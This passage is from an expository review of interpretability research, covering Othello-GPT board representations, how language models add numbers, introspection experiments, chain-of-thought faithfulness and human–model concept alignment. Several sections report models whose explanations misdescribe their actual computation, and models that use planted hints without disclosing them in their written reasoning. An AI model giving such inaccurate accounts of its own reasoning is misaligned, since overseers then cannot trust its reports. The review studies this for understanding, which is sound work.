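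The new labels also made interventions much simpler. To change who owned a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" at that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the change. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which left an average of 0.02 errors.

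Like the probes, some of the network's attention heads gave evidence for the new labels. Some of these heads drew only on moves by the player about to move, and others only on the opponent's moves.

### A better label, but still a human one

Li and colleagues found the network's representation of the board and changed it using the original labels, but those labels led them to mistake a linear encoding for a nonlinear one. A researcher who had used only linear probes with the same labels could easily have concluded that the network did not represent the board at all.

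Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The labels "mine" and "yours" make sense in hindsight, though black and white are the obvious ones for anyone watching a game. The network predicts moves for both players, and with "mine" and "yours" one rule covers both: a legal move is an empty square next to a line of "yours" that ends in "mine". With black and white, the network would need two versions of the rule.

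However, "mine" and "yours" are human ideas too, and an Othello player might well have suggested them, so the result is poor evidence that networks use concepts foreign to people. Both descriptions of the board seemed natural, but only one made the encoding linear. Researchers found out which by measuring and intervening, which they could do because they knew the true board after every move. Researchers studying a language model often have no such record to relabel.

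The choice of labels can determine whether an encoding counts as linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a model of the physical world whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. Its activity is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

### One board or many local rules?

Researchers have since disagreed about whether Othello-GPT has a coherent model of the game or a large collection of rules of thumb. Mitchell (2025) reviews the evidence in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, finds some support for both views, and points out that nobody has defined "world model" rigorously. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how the network computes the state of the board, how it stores that state, and what it uses it for.

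OthelloGPT seems to work out the board largely through local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes one that is roughly as follows: if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This rule is often wrong because it doesn't take into account who owned B4 and C4 before the move, but later layers correct the mistakes.

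Other rules help the network to choose legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well with short rules about the board. The researchers then switched off neurons that detected one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases when that pattern made the move legal, and in 8 per cent when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of recognizing legal moves.

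Readers of Lin and colleagues' post replied that local rules may be close to the best such a network can do, though the phrase "bag of heuristics" makes them sound like a failure to learn the game properly. A person would update the board after each move, which can take 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. A layer also can't use its own output from earlier moves, because each layer draws only on the layers below it. Even an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a long series of local checks to someone who saw only the processor running.

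A network can work out a board piecemeal and still store it in an orderly way. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that combines one set of vectors for the squares with another for the labels. It matched the linear probe's 99 per cent accuracy with a little over half as many parameters.

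The vectors for the squares also partly preserved the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were squares that touch it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares predicted how similar their vectors were, with an R² of 0.54. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, R² was 0.24, so the probe and the game account for some of this structure but not all.

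This is closer to an imagistic format than anything researchers have found in the decoded world map, where each place had a separate activation. But squares in the same row, column or diagonal also had more similar vectors. Players trap discs along those lines, so the similarity may reflect which squares affect one another in the game. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network uses this structure, and they acknowledge that their method requires researchers to know what structure to look for.

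There is also evidence that one network can use the same board representation for different games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games, such as standard Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on one game could change the network's representation of the board in the second game nearly as well as probes trained on the second game itself.

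In another pair, the rules were the same but the names of the squares were scrambled. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of all the directions in a layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The two boards had the same arrangement inside the network but different orientations. Different networks may also learn similar representations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found highly similar board features in them.

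### Does the network rely on the board?

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks a board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

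They propose a stricter test. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after each of them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarizes the results for Othello. The network trained on random games treats such sequences as equivalent, but the one trained on championship games does not. The championship network also produces mostly invalid games when researchers replace even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

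The two networks' training games differed in both number and kind. Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games, in which expert players chose their moves strategically, compared with 20 million random ones. The board was also harder to read in their championship network, where even nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4 per cent of squares. So a network's training seems to affect whether it forms a coherent board, and a finding about one Othello network may not hold for another.

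A network may also represent the board without using that representation for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave trained networks small new datasets in which the answer depended on the board, then looked at how the networks generalized. The Othello networks tended to generalize according to which moves were legal next rather than the board itself. This test avoids the labelling problem because it depends only on whether two boards are the same, not on whether the discs are labelled black and white or "mine" and "yours".

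Othello-GPT may not always need the whole board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. But changing the network's internal board at this stage still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the change, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts. The network is also less reliable late in the game. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58.

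## How language models add, and how they say they add

An Othello network cannot describe how it tracks the board, but people can ask a chatbot how it reached an answer. Addition is useful for comparing the chatbot's explanation with its computation, because most people learned the same written method at school and would recognize it in either one.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), but the trace showed that it had used a different method.

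### Two paths to 95

The researchers built a replacement model to follow the calculation. This second network roughly reproduces the original but has 30 million features in place of neurons. People can interpret many of these features, and the researchers could map which ones raised or lowered which others on a given prompt.

For "36+59=", the map had two parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

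This method doesn't need to carry a 1. Carrying is necessary in the schoolbook method because the tens column starts with only the 3 and the 5. The rough path uses both whole numbers, so its estimate already includes the extra ten. That estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the original model uses the feature, and not just the replacement model.

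The map could still be missing something, because the replacement model is an imperfect copy and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The self-report was partly right, in that the model seems to have memorized the sum of 6 and 9, as many people have, but it differed from the trace at the carry.

### Adding by turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how three open models represent the numbers themselves. They found that a straight line and four circles describe the activation for a number well. As the number increases, it moves steadily along the line and goes round the circles once every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a coil, or helix. The formula for a number a is

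activation = C × [a, cos(360° × a/2), sin(360° × a/2), …, cos(360° × a/100), sin(360° × a/100)]

The square brackets hold nine values, one for the line and two for each circle, and C is a table of weights fitted to the model. To add two numbers on a circle, the model only has to add their angles. Here is 36 + 59:

| Goes round once every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
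|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The other circles are useful because neighbouring numbers on the last circle are only 3.6° apart. If the model's angle came out 7° too small, that circle would give 93 instead of 95. On the circle for 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so with the same error the sum would still end in 5. The last circle therefore does much the same job as the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the others do the job of the last-digit path.

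To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix for the right one. In GPT-J, one of the three models, this shifted the output towards the right answer about 86 per cent as much as inserting the real activation did. Inserting a general-purpose summary of the activation had about 73 per cent of the effect. The helix did worse than the summary at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so it probably leaves out some of the information about numbers that the models use.

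They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the models use a trigonometric identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

### One method or a bag of rules?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied two of the same models and two others from the Llama family, and concluded that the models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of Llama-3-8B's arithmetic, and they matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each rule makes some answers slightly more likely, and the right answer becomes the most likely because many rules add to its probability.

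When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. The neurons did less to promote the right answer on the problems it got wrong.

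These accounts conflict partly because they describe the model at different levels. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but together with a neuron for odd sums, it gives the position on the circle for 2.

Feucht and colleagues, who showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out months, found that 28 neurons in one layer do most of that layer's adding. The neurons form clusters that each work on one circle. Each neuron in a cluster adds a vector in its own fixed direction, and the sum of these vectors points to the correct angle on the circle. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86. When the researchers switched off only the neurons that track whether a number is odd or even, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer,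 such as 94 or 96 instead of 95.

In this model, the circles explain how a collection of narrow rules can produce exact sums. But a rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not obviously belong to any circle. Nikankin and colleagues also found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation, so an explanation of addition may not extend to division.

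Human assumptions influenced both studies. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rules by patterns that people can recognize. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the circle for 100 partly because people count in tens. That choice looks safe because the models learned from text written in base ten.

A model's method also depends on how its tokenizer splits numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in small models trained only on addition, circles emerged when the answer was split into several tokens, because the model then had to compute each piece as a remainder. When the answer was a single token, whether circles emerged depended on the training procedure. In other language models, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, which is closer to how people write a sum down.

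### What happens to the carry

When adding longer numbers, a model writes the answer piece by piece from the left, so each piece must include any carry from the columns further right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and concluded that it estimates this carry as a graded quantity. Suppose the next column to the right adds up to 14 and the one after it to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which the model should round down to a carry of 1. If the total is 0.98, a small error can change the carry from 0 to 1, and the model's mistakes clustered near such thresholds.

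Mistakes by larger models fit this account. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested three older models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on long sums. Between 63 and 92 per cent of their errors came from misaligning the numbers or from getting the carry wrong when a column added up to 9 or 10. With the schoolbook method, a column that adds up to 10 should be no harder than one that adds up to 17.

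However, Wen and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from the last layer, just before the model chooses a digit. If a model gave two digits similar probabilities for any reason, its activation might fall between the activations typical of each, so the graded pattern could reflect uncertainty about the answer instead of a graded carry.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used linear probes to decode carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then tried to change the carries by swapping activations between sums that differed in one carry. Each swap should have changed only one digit of the answer. The best method produced the predicted answer in 8 of 64 cases, and another method never did. The carry may be spread across many parts of the network, or the interventions may have missed it, so it is still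 unclear whether this model adds by carrying.

### Why the explanation sounds human

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and how it says it adds to two kinds of learning. Training strengthened whatever internal steps made correct sums more likely, without specifying which steps to use. The model learned to explain addition from text written by people, who describe carrying the 1. That text doesn't describe how the model's own layers add, which is by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit.

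The explanation is also a separate computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model writes it in a later pass through the network, with the answer already in its input. Nothing guarantees that this pass draws on the activations that produced the answer. A different model or a schoolteacher could have written the same explanation from "36 + 59 = 95" alone.

People do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but they said they had chosen it for its quality. When asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what would cause it, so an observer who shares those theories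 would give the same explanation. Hurlburt's participants gave conflicting accounts of something even simpler, how often they talk to themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson's argument was about the causes of behaviour, and they did not deny that people know a good deal about what they are currently thinking or feeling. Similarly, a model might misdescribe how it adds and still be able to report some of its own states.

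### Testing self-report against an outsider

A correct self-report is weak evidence of inside knowledge if an outsider could have given the same report. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues therefore trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the second lacked. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar advantage in leading models, though their performance didn't carry over easily from one task to another.

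Other tests have found no such advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Song and colleagues in which models judged matters such as whether a sentence was grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models'. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage.

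Whether a model's self-report counts as a success can depend on what it is compared with. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, and they consider this a minimal case of self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring the model to do better than another model that sees the same prompt and sentence.

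*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) tested whether models know something closer to a process. The researchers trained models to have particular preferences, such as how much weight to give each attribute when choosing between options. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy. Further training on such reports made the models' reports more accurate, including about decisions they had not been trained to make. The models could not have learned these weights from existing text, so they were not just repeating a familiar human explanation. But a model could correctly report how much each attribute influences its choices without knowing how its layers combine the attributes.

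### Putting a concept into a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal state and test whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

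With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, so that it couldn't work out the answer by reading its own text. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards agreement. Random changes to its activations were less effective, even when larger, and produced detections in 9 of 100 trials.

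The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the details it gives about how an injection feels.

Later studies suggest that detecting a change and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect a change but not identify it, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the two abilities to largely different parts of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

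The same study found that training affects whether a model reports what it detects. Before its later training, Gemma reported detecting something in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was an injection. The finished model did so in 10.8 per cent of trials with an injection and in none without. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests from its activations, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. Models learn to deny having thoughts, which seems to keep them from reporting some of what they could.

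Instructions have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that detection was possible. This raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any increase in false alarms.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) got a much more negative result with eight open models. The models did no better than chance at reporting whether someone had altered their computation, scoring 0.5007 over more than 78,000 measurements on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in two models a linear probe detected the alterations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, and a model trained to report them correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The alterations lowered one Qwen model's expressed confidence but never changed its yes-or-no answer.

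Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, and some of the alterations were not injected concepts, so the result doesn't contradict the successes in larger models. It shows that information can be present where a model forms its answer without affecting what the model reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found the same with pain. An injected pain state changed how a model behaved, but the model reported it more often than in control trials in only one test, by 2.2 percentage points.

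Ferrara also cites a study in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. They may be detecting an anomaly without identifying it as internal. Even the clearest successes concern content, such as whether "dust" is present. None of these experiments tested whether a model could report the format of a representation or the steps of a calculation, which is the kind of report Claude 3.5 Haiku got wrong.

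### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after answering. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and that text can affect the answer because the model reads each line before writing the next.

Written reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the questions. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests this happens partly because a network does many things at once, while text presents one step at a time. A model asked for the square root of 144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure and match the question to similar ones. Its written solution would probably mention only one of these.

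An omission is hard to interpret, though. *What Would Falsify It?* notes that the computation that produces an explanation may not use the hint, or may use it without mentioning it, and the text looks the same in both cases. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt, which undermines tests that change the prompt and compare the results.

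*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical standard, which is that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on related questions. Models' explanations do contain useful information by this standard. But the story about carrying the 1 would pass easily, because anyone who believed it would correctly predict that the model answers 95 to 58 + 37. In Hurlburt's terms, the story has validity because it predicts the answers, but it lacks fidelity.

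Dalton's experiments with Olmo-3-7B give the best reason to take written steps seriously. Writing out its reasoning raised the fully trained model's accuracy on sums by 6.2 percentage points. Versions from earlier in training also did better with the fully trained model's reasoning than with their own or each other's. When Dalton stopped the fully trained model from attending to particular statements it had written, blocking statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen ones did.

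So a model that writes "carry the 1" before its answer may depend on that carry, even though Dalton could not control the sum by manipulating the carry inside the network. But the text doesn't show how the model produced each line. The model could get 15 by adding angles, write "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", and then use that line in later steps.

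## Odd-one-out judgements: evidence that models and people converge

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by a method that nobody learns at school, but models resemble people more closely in some other tasks. Models and people give similar answers when asked which everyday objects belong together, and similar properties explain those answers. This is the best argument for trusting introspection more than the earlier cases would suggest. If models group things much as people do, a researcher's own sense of which things belong together should be a fair guide to how a model groups them.

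### The triplet task

In the triplet task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a large collection of such judgements, covering 1,854 objects, and explains why the third object matters. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but they might not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

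There are more than a billion possible triplets, so researchers collect a sample and look for a small set of properties that would explain the choices. They give each object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, and adjust the weights until they predict the choices as well as possible. Here is a simplified example with invented weights:

| | Dimension A | Dimension B | Dimension C |
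|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The similarity of two objects is the product of their weights on each dimension, summed over all dimensions. It is 1 for tomato and milk, 1 for tomato and wine, 2 for milk and wine, and 0 for the table and any of the others. The chance that someone pairs two objects is proportional to e raised to their similarity. With tomato, milk and table, the chance of pairing tomato with milk is e/(e + 1 + 1), or 58 per cent, so the table is the most likely odd one out. With tomato, milk and wine, the chance of pairing milk with wine is e²/(e² + e + e), also 58 per cent, so the tomato is the most likely odd one out.

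The dimensions come without names, so someone has to look at the objects with the highest weights on each one and decide what it represents, such as food, drink or furniture.

### Sixty-six dimensions

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave two models, both now old, the same 4.7 million triplets that other researchers had given to people. ChatGPT-3.5 received short descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The team kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 already found for people.

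| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest score possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Dimensions that closely matched a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Dimensions needed for a typical object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

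The readable dimensions included animals, food, electronics and transport. The method favours readable dimensions because it allows each object only a few weights, and none can cancel another out. But it doesn't guarantee them, since the dimensions Du and colleagues recovered from random representations made no sense.

Du and colleagues also used the dimensions to predict which scenes would produce similar brain activity in people looking at photographs. Gemini's dimensions did about 85 per cent as well as those from human judgements, and ChatGPT's did about 60 per cent as well. The dimensions matched brain activity most closely in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places.

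People and the models differed mostly on appearance. People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, and neither model did, although Gemini saw the photographs in colour. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock.

Other studies have also found that models are less human-like about the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts. The models matched people well on features such as emotion, but less well on features related to perception and movement. Yet Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, found that GPT models' similarity ratings correlated with people's for all six kinds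 of sensory experience tested. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that describes how people hear musical pitch. So language carries a good deal of information about how sensations relate to one another, even if models fall short on other sensory features.

### How much of the agreement comes from word statistics?

A fairly simple system can match people's similarity judgements quite well. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of how similar 67 objects were to one another with the average ratings of eight people. It used representational similarity analysis, which tabulates the similarity of every pair of items for each system and then correlates the tables. GPT-5-mini scored 0.776 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.765. GloVe's static word vectors scored 0.643,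 higher than GPT-3.5's 0.456. GloVe is built from how often words occur together, so much of the human pattern is already present in those statistics.

A single broad property can also account for a good score. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used an odd-one-out task with words and attributed the match between models and people to concreteness, which separates words like "hammer" from ones like "justice".

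It is also hard to draw conclusions about a model's internal states from the 66 dimensions, because they describe its answers. Du and colleagues checked two open models by comparing the similarities implied by their choices with the similarities between their activations. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen's choices matched people's much better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42). Those activations came from the part of Qwen that processes images, so later processing may have made the answers more human-like. Still, a model's human-like answers don't show that any particular layer groups objects the way people do.

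### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by working from the activations of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. They used its activations near the output to calculate which of three images was the odd one out. They recovered 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices, compared with 68 for people.

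The similarity tables for VGG-16 and people correlated at 0.55. But when experts labelled the dimensions without knowing which system they came from, most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as being food or a tool. More of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed meaning with appearance. Four other vision networks showed the same bias. Du and colleagues found that language models relied less on appearance than people did. What a model learns from seems to matter a great deal. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision network's training data and objective affected how well it matched human choices much more than its size and architecture, which had almost no effect.

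Even the dimensions that seemed to match differed. One VGG-16 dimension looked like "animal", judging by the images with the highest weights, but some animals scored very low on it, and some cages and pieces of mesh scored high. Mahner and colleagues had applied standard interpretability methods to the network's dimensions, including heatmaps of the relevant parts of an image and artificial images designed to score as high as possible, and the results supported the human labels. They found the mismatch only when they looked for images on which the network and people disagreed.

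The network and people also often made the same choice based on different dimensions. Someone who saw only the choices would have counted these cases as agreement.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious claim than the comparisons so far, which were between people and particular models. It proposes that capable systems trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It compares this model to the ideal reality that Plato thought lay behind what people perceive, with images and text as two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

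"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which should rule out many of the remaining alternatives.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured convergence between vision models and language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten others whose activations were most similar in the vision model. It then found the ten nearest neighbours of the picture's caption in the language model, and counted how many neighbours the two sets shared. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that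 did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

The highest score between language and vision models was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the models clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also acknowledge that a picture and a caption contain different information. They add that AI researchers often set out to build human-like systems, which could cause some of the convergence.

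Most of this evidence compares models with each other, and models could become more alike without becoming more like people. The claim that models also converge with people depends on separate evidence, such as the brain data and the finding that colours are arranged similarly in human perception, in language models and in statistics on which colours occur together in images.

### What survived the tests of 2026

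In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that a model's size can inflate similarity scores. On some measures, even unrelated representations get a positive score when each activation contains many numbers and there are few items to compare. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two ten-layer models allow 100 comparisons, while two forty-layer models allow 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

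Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, recalculating, and counting only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. The correction lowered the correlation between the language model's capability and CKA, a measure that uses all the similarities at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them.

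*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with CKA. Untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained ones scored 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so a high score alone isn't evidence of a shared model of reality.

How many neighbours two models share also depends on how many items there are to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, and the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car as a neighbour because it is the only other car. Among millions of items, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored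 between 0.35 and 0.62, so agreement was still possible in the larger collection.

Agreement on broader neighbourhoods, the nearest 1 per cent of items, stayed stable. Longer captions brought language and vision closer, but the improvement levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models with better reasoning scores no longer matched vision models more closely, contrary to the original trend.

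In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. For each model, they joined all the items into a single network, using the shortest links that would connect them all, and then compared which links the models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after correction for chance. When the links also had to match in length, the models agreed less, and agreement rose less with capability.

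Models trained on pictures and models trained on text agree about which broad kinds of things belong together, but much less about exact distances or how to arrange the members of a category. A researcher can be fairly confident that a language model will group dogs with wolves, but not that it will order dog breeds by appearance.

### What a similarity score leaves out

Suppose one system stores small figures as pictures, each a two-by-two grid of filled and empty squares, and another stores four statements about each figure, such as "the top left square is filled". In the first system, an L made of three squares differs from a vertical bar of two by one square, and from a single dot by two. In the second, it differs from the bar by one statement and from the dot by two. The systems' similarity tables are identical, so representational similarity analysis would give them a perfect score,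 although one is imagistic and the other propositional. Anderson's objection to inferring format from response times applies equally to inferring it from similarity.

Similarity also doesn't determine what a representation stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, VGG-16's "animal" dimension might represent animals and sometimes respond to cages by mistake, or it might represent a wider class that includes both. Its correlation with the human dimension is the same in either case. The paper recommends studying what a system uses a representation for, which is closer to intervening causally than to comparing tables.

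### Averages hide the people who differ

Most of these comparisons pool judgements from many people, which hides the differences between them. Du and colleagues used judgements from 12,340 people, but each person made only about 380, far too few to recover 66 dimensions for one person. If aphantasia was as common among them as in the general population, several hundred of them had it, but the pooled dimensions can't show whether those people judged differently.

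*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) shows how much averaging can change the result. The researchers asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and to do the same with captions of those photographs. The average photograph arrangement correlated with the average caption arrangement at 0.781, but the correlation was 0.161 when the researchers compared individuals' arrangements.

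Averaging has this effect because it keeps what people share, while their differences tend to cancel out. If any two people's arrangements correlated at 0.161, the averages of two separate groups of 63 would correlate at about 0.92. A model that matches the average may therefore not closely match any one person. The low correlation between individuals does not prove that people organize scenes very differently, though, because some of the differences come from carelessness.

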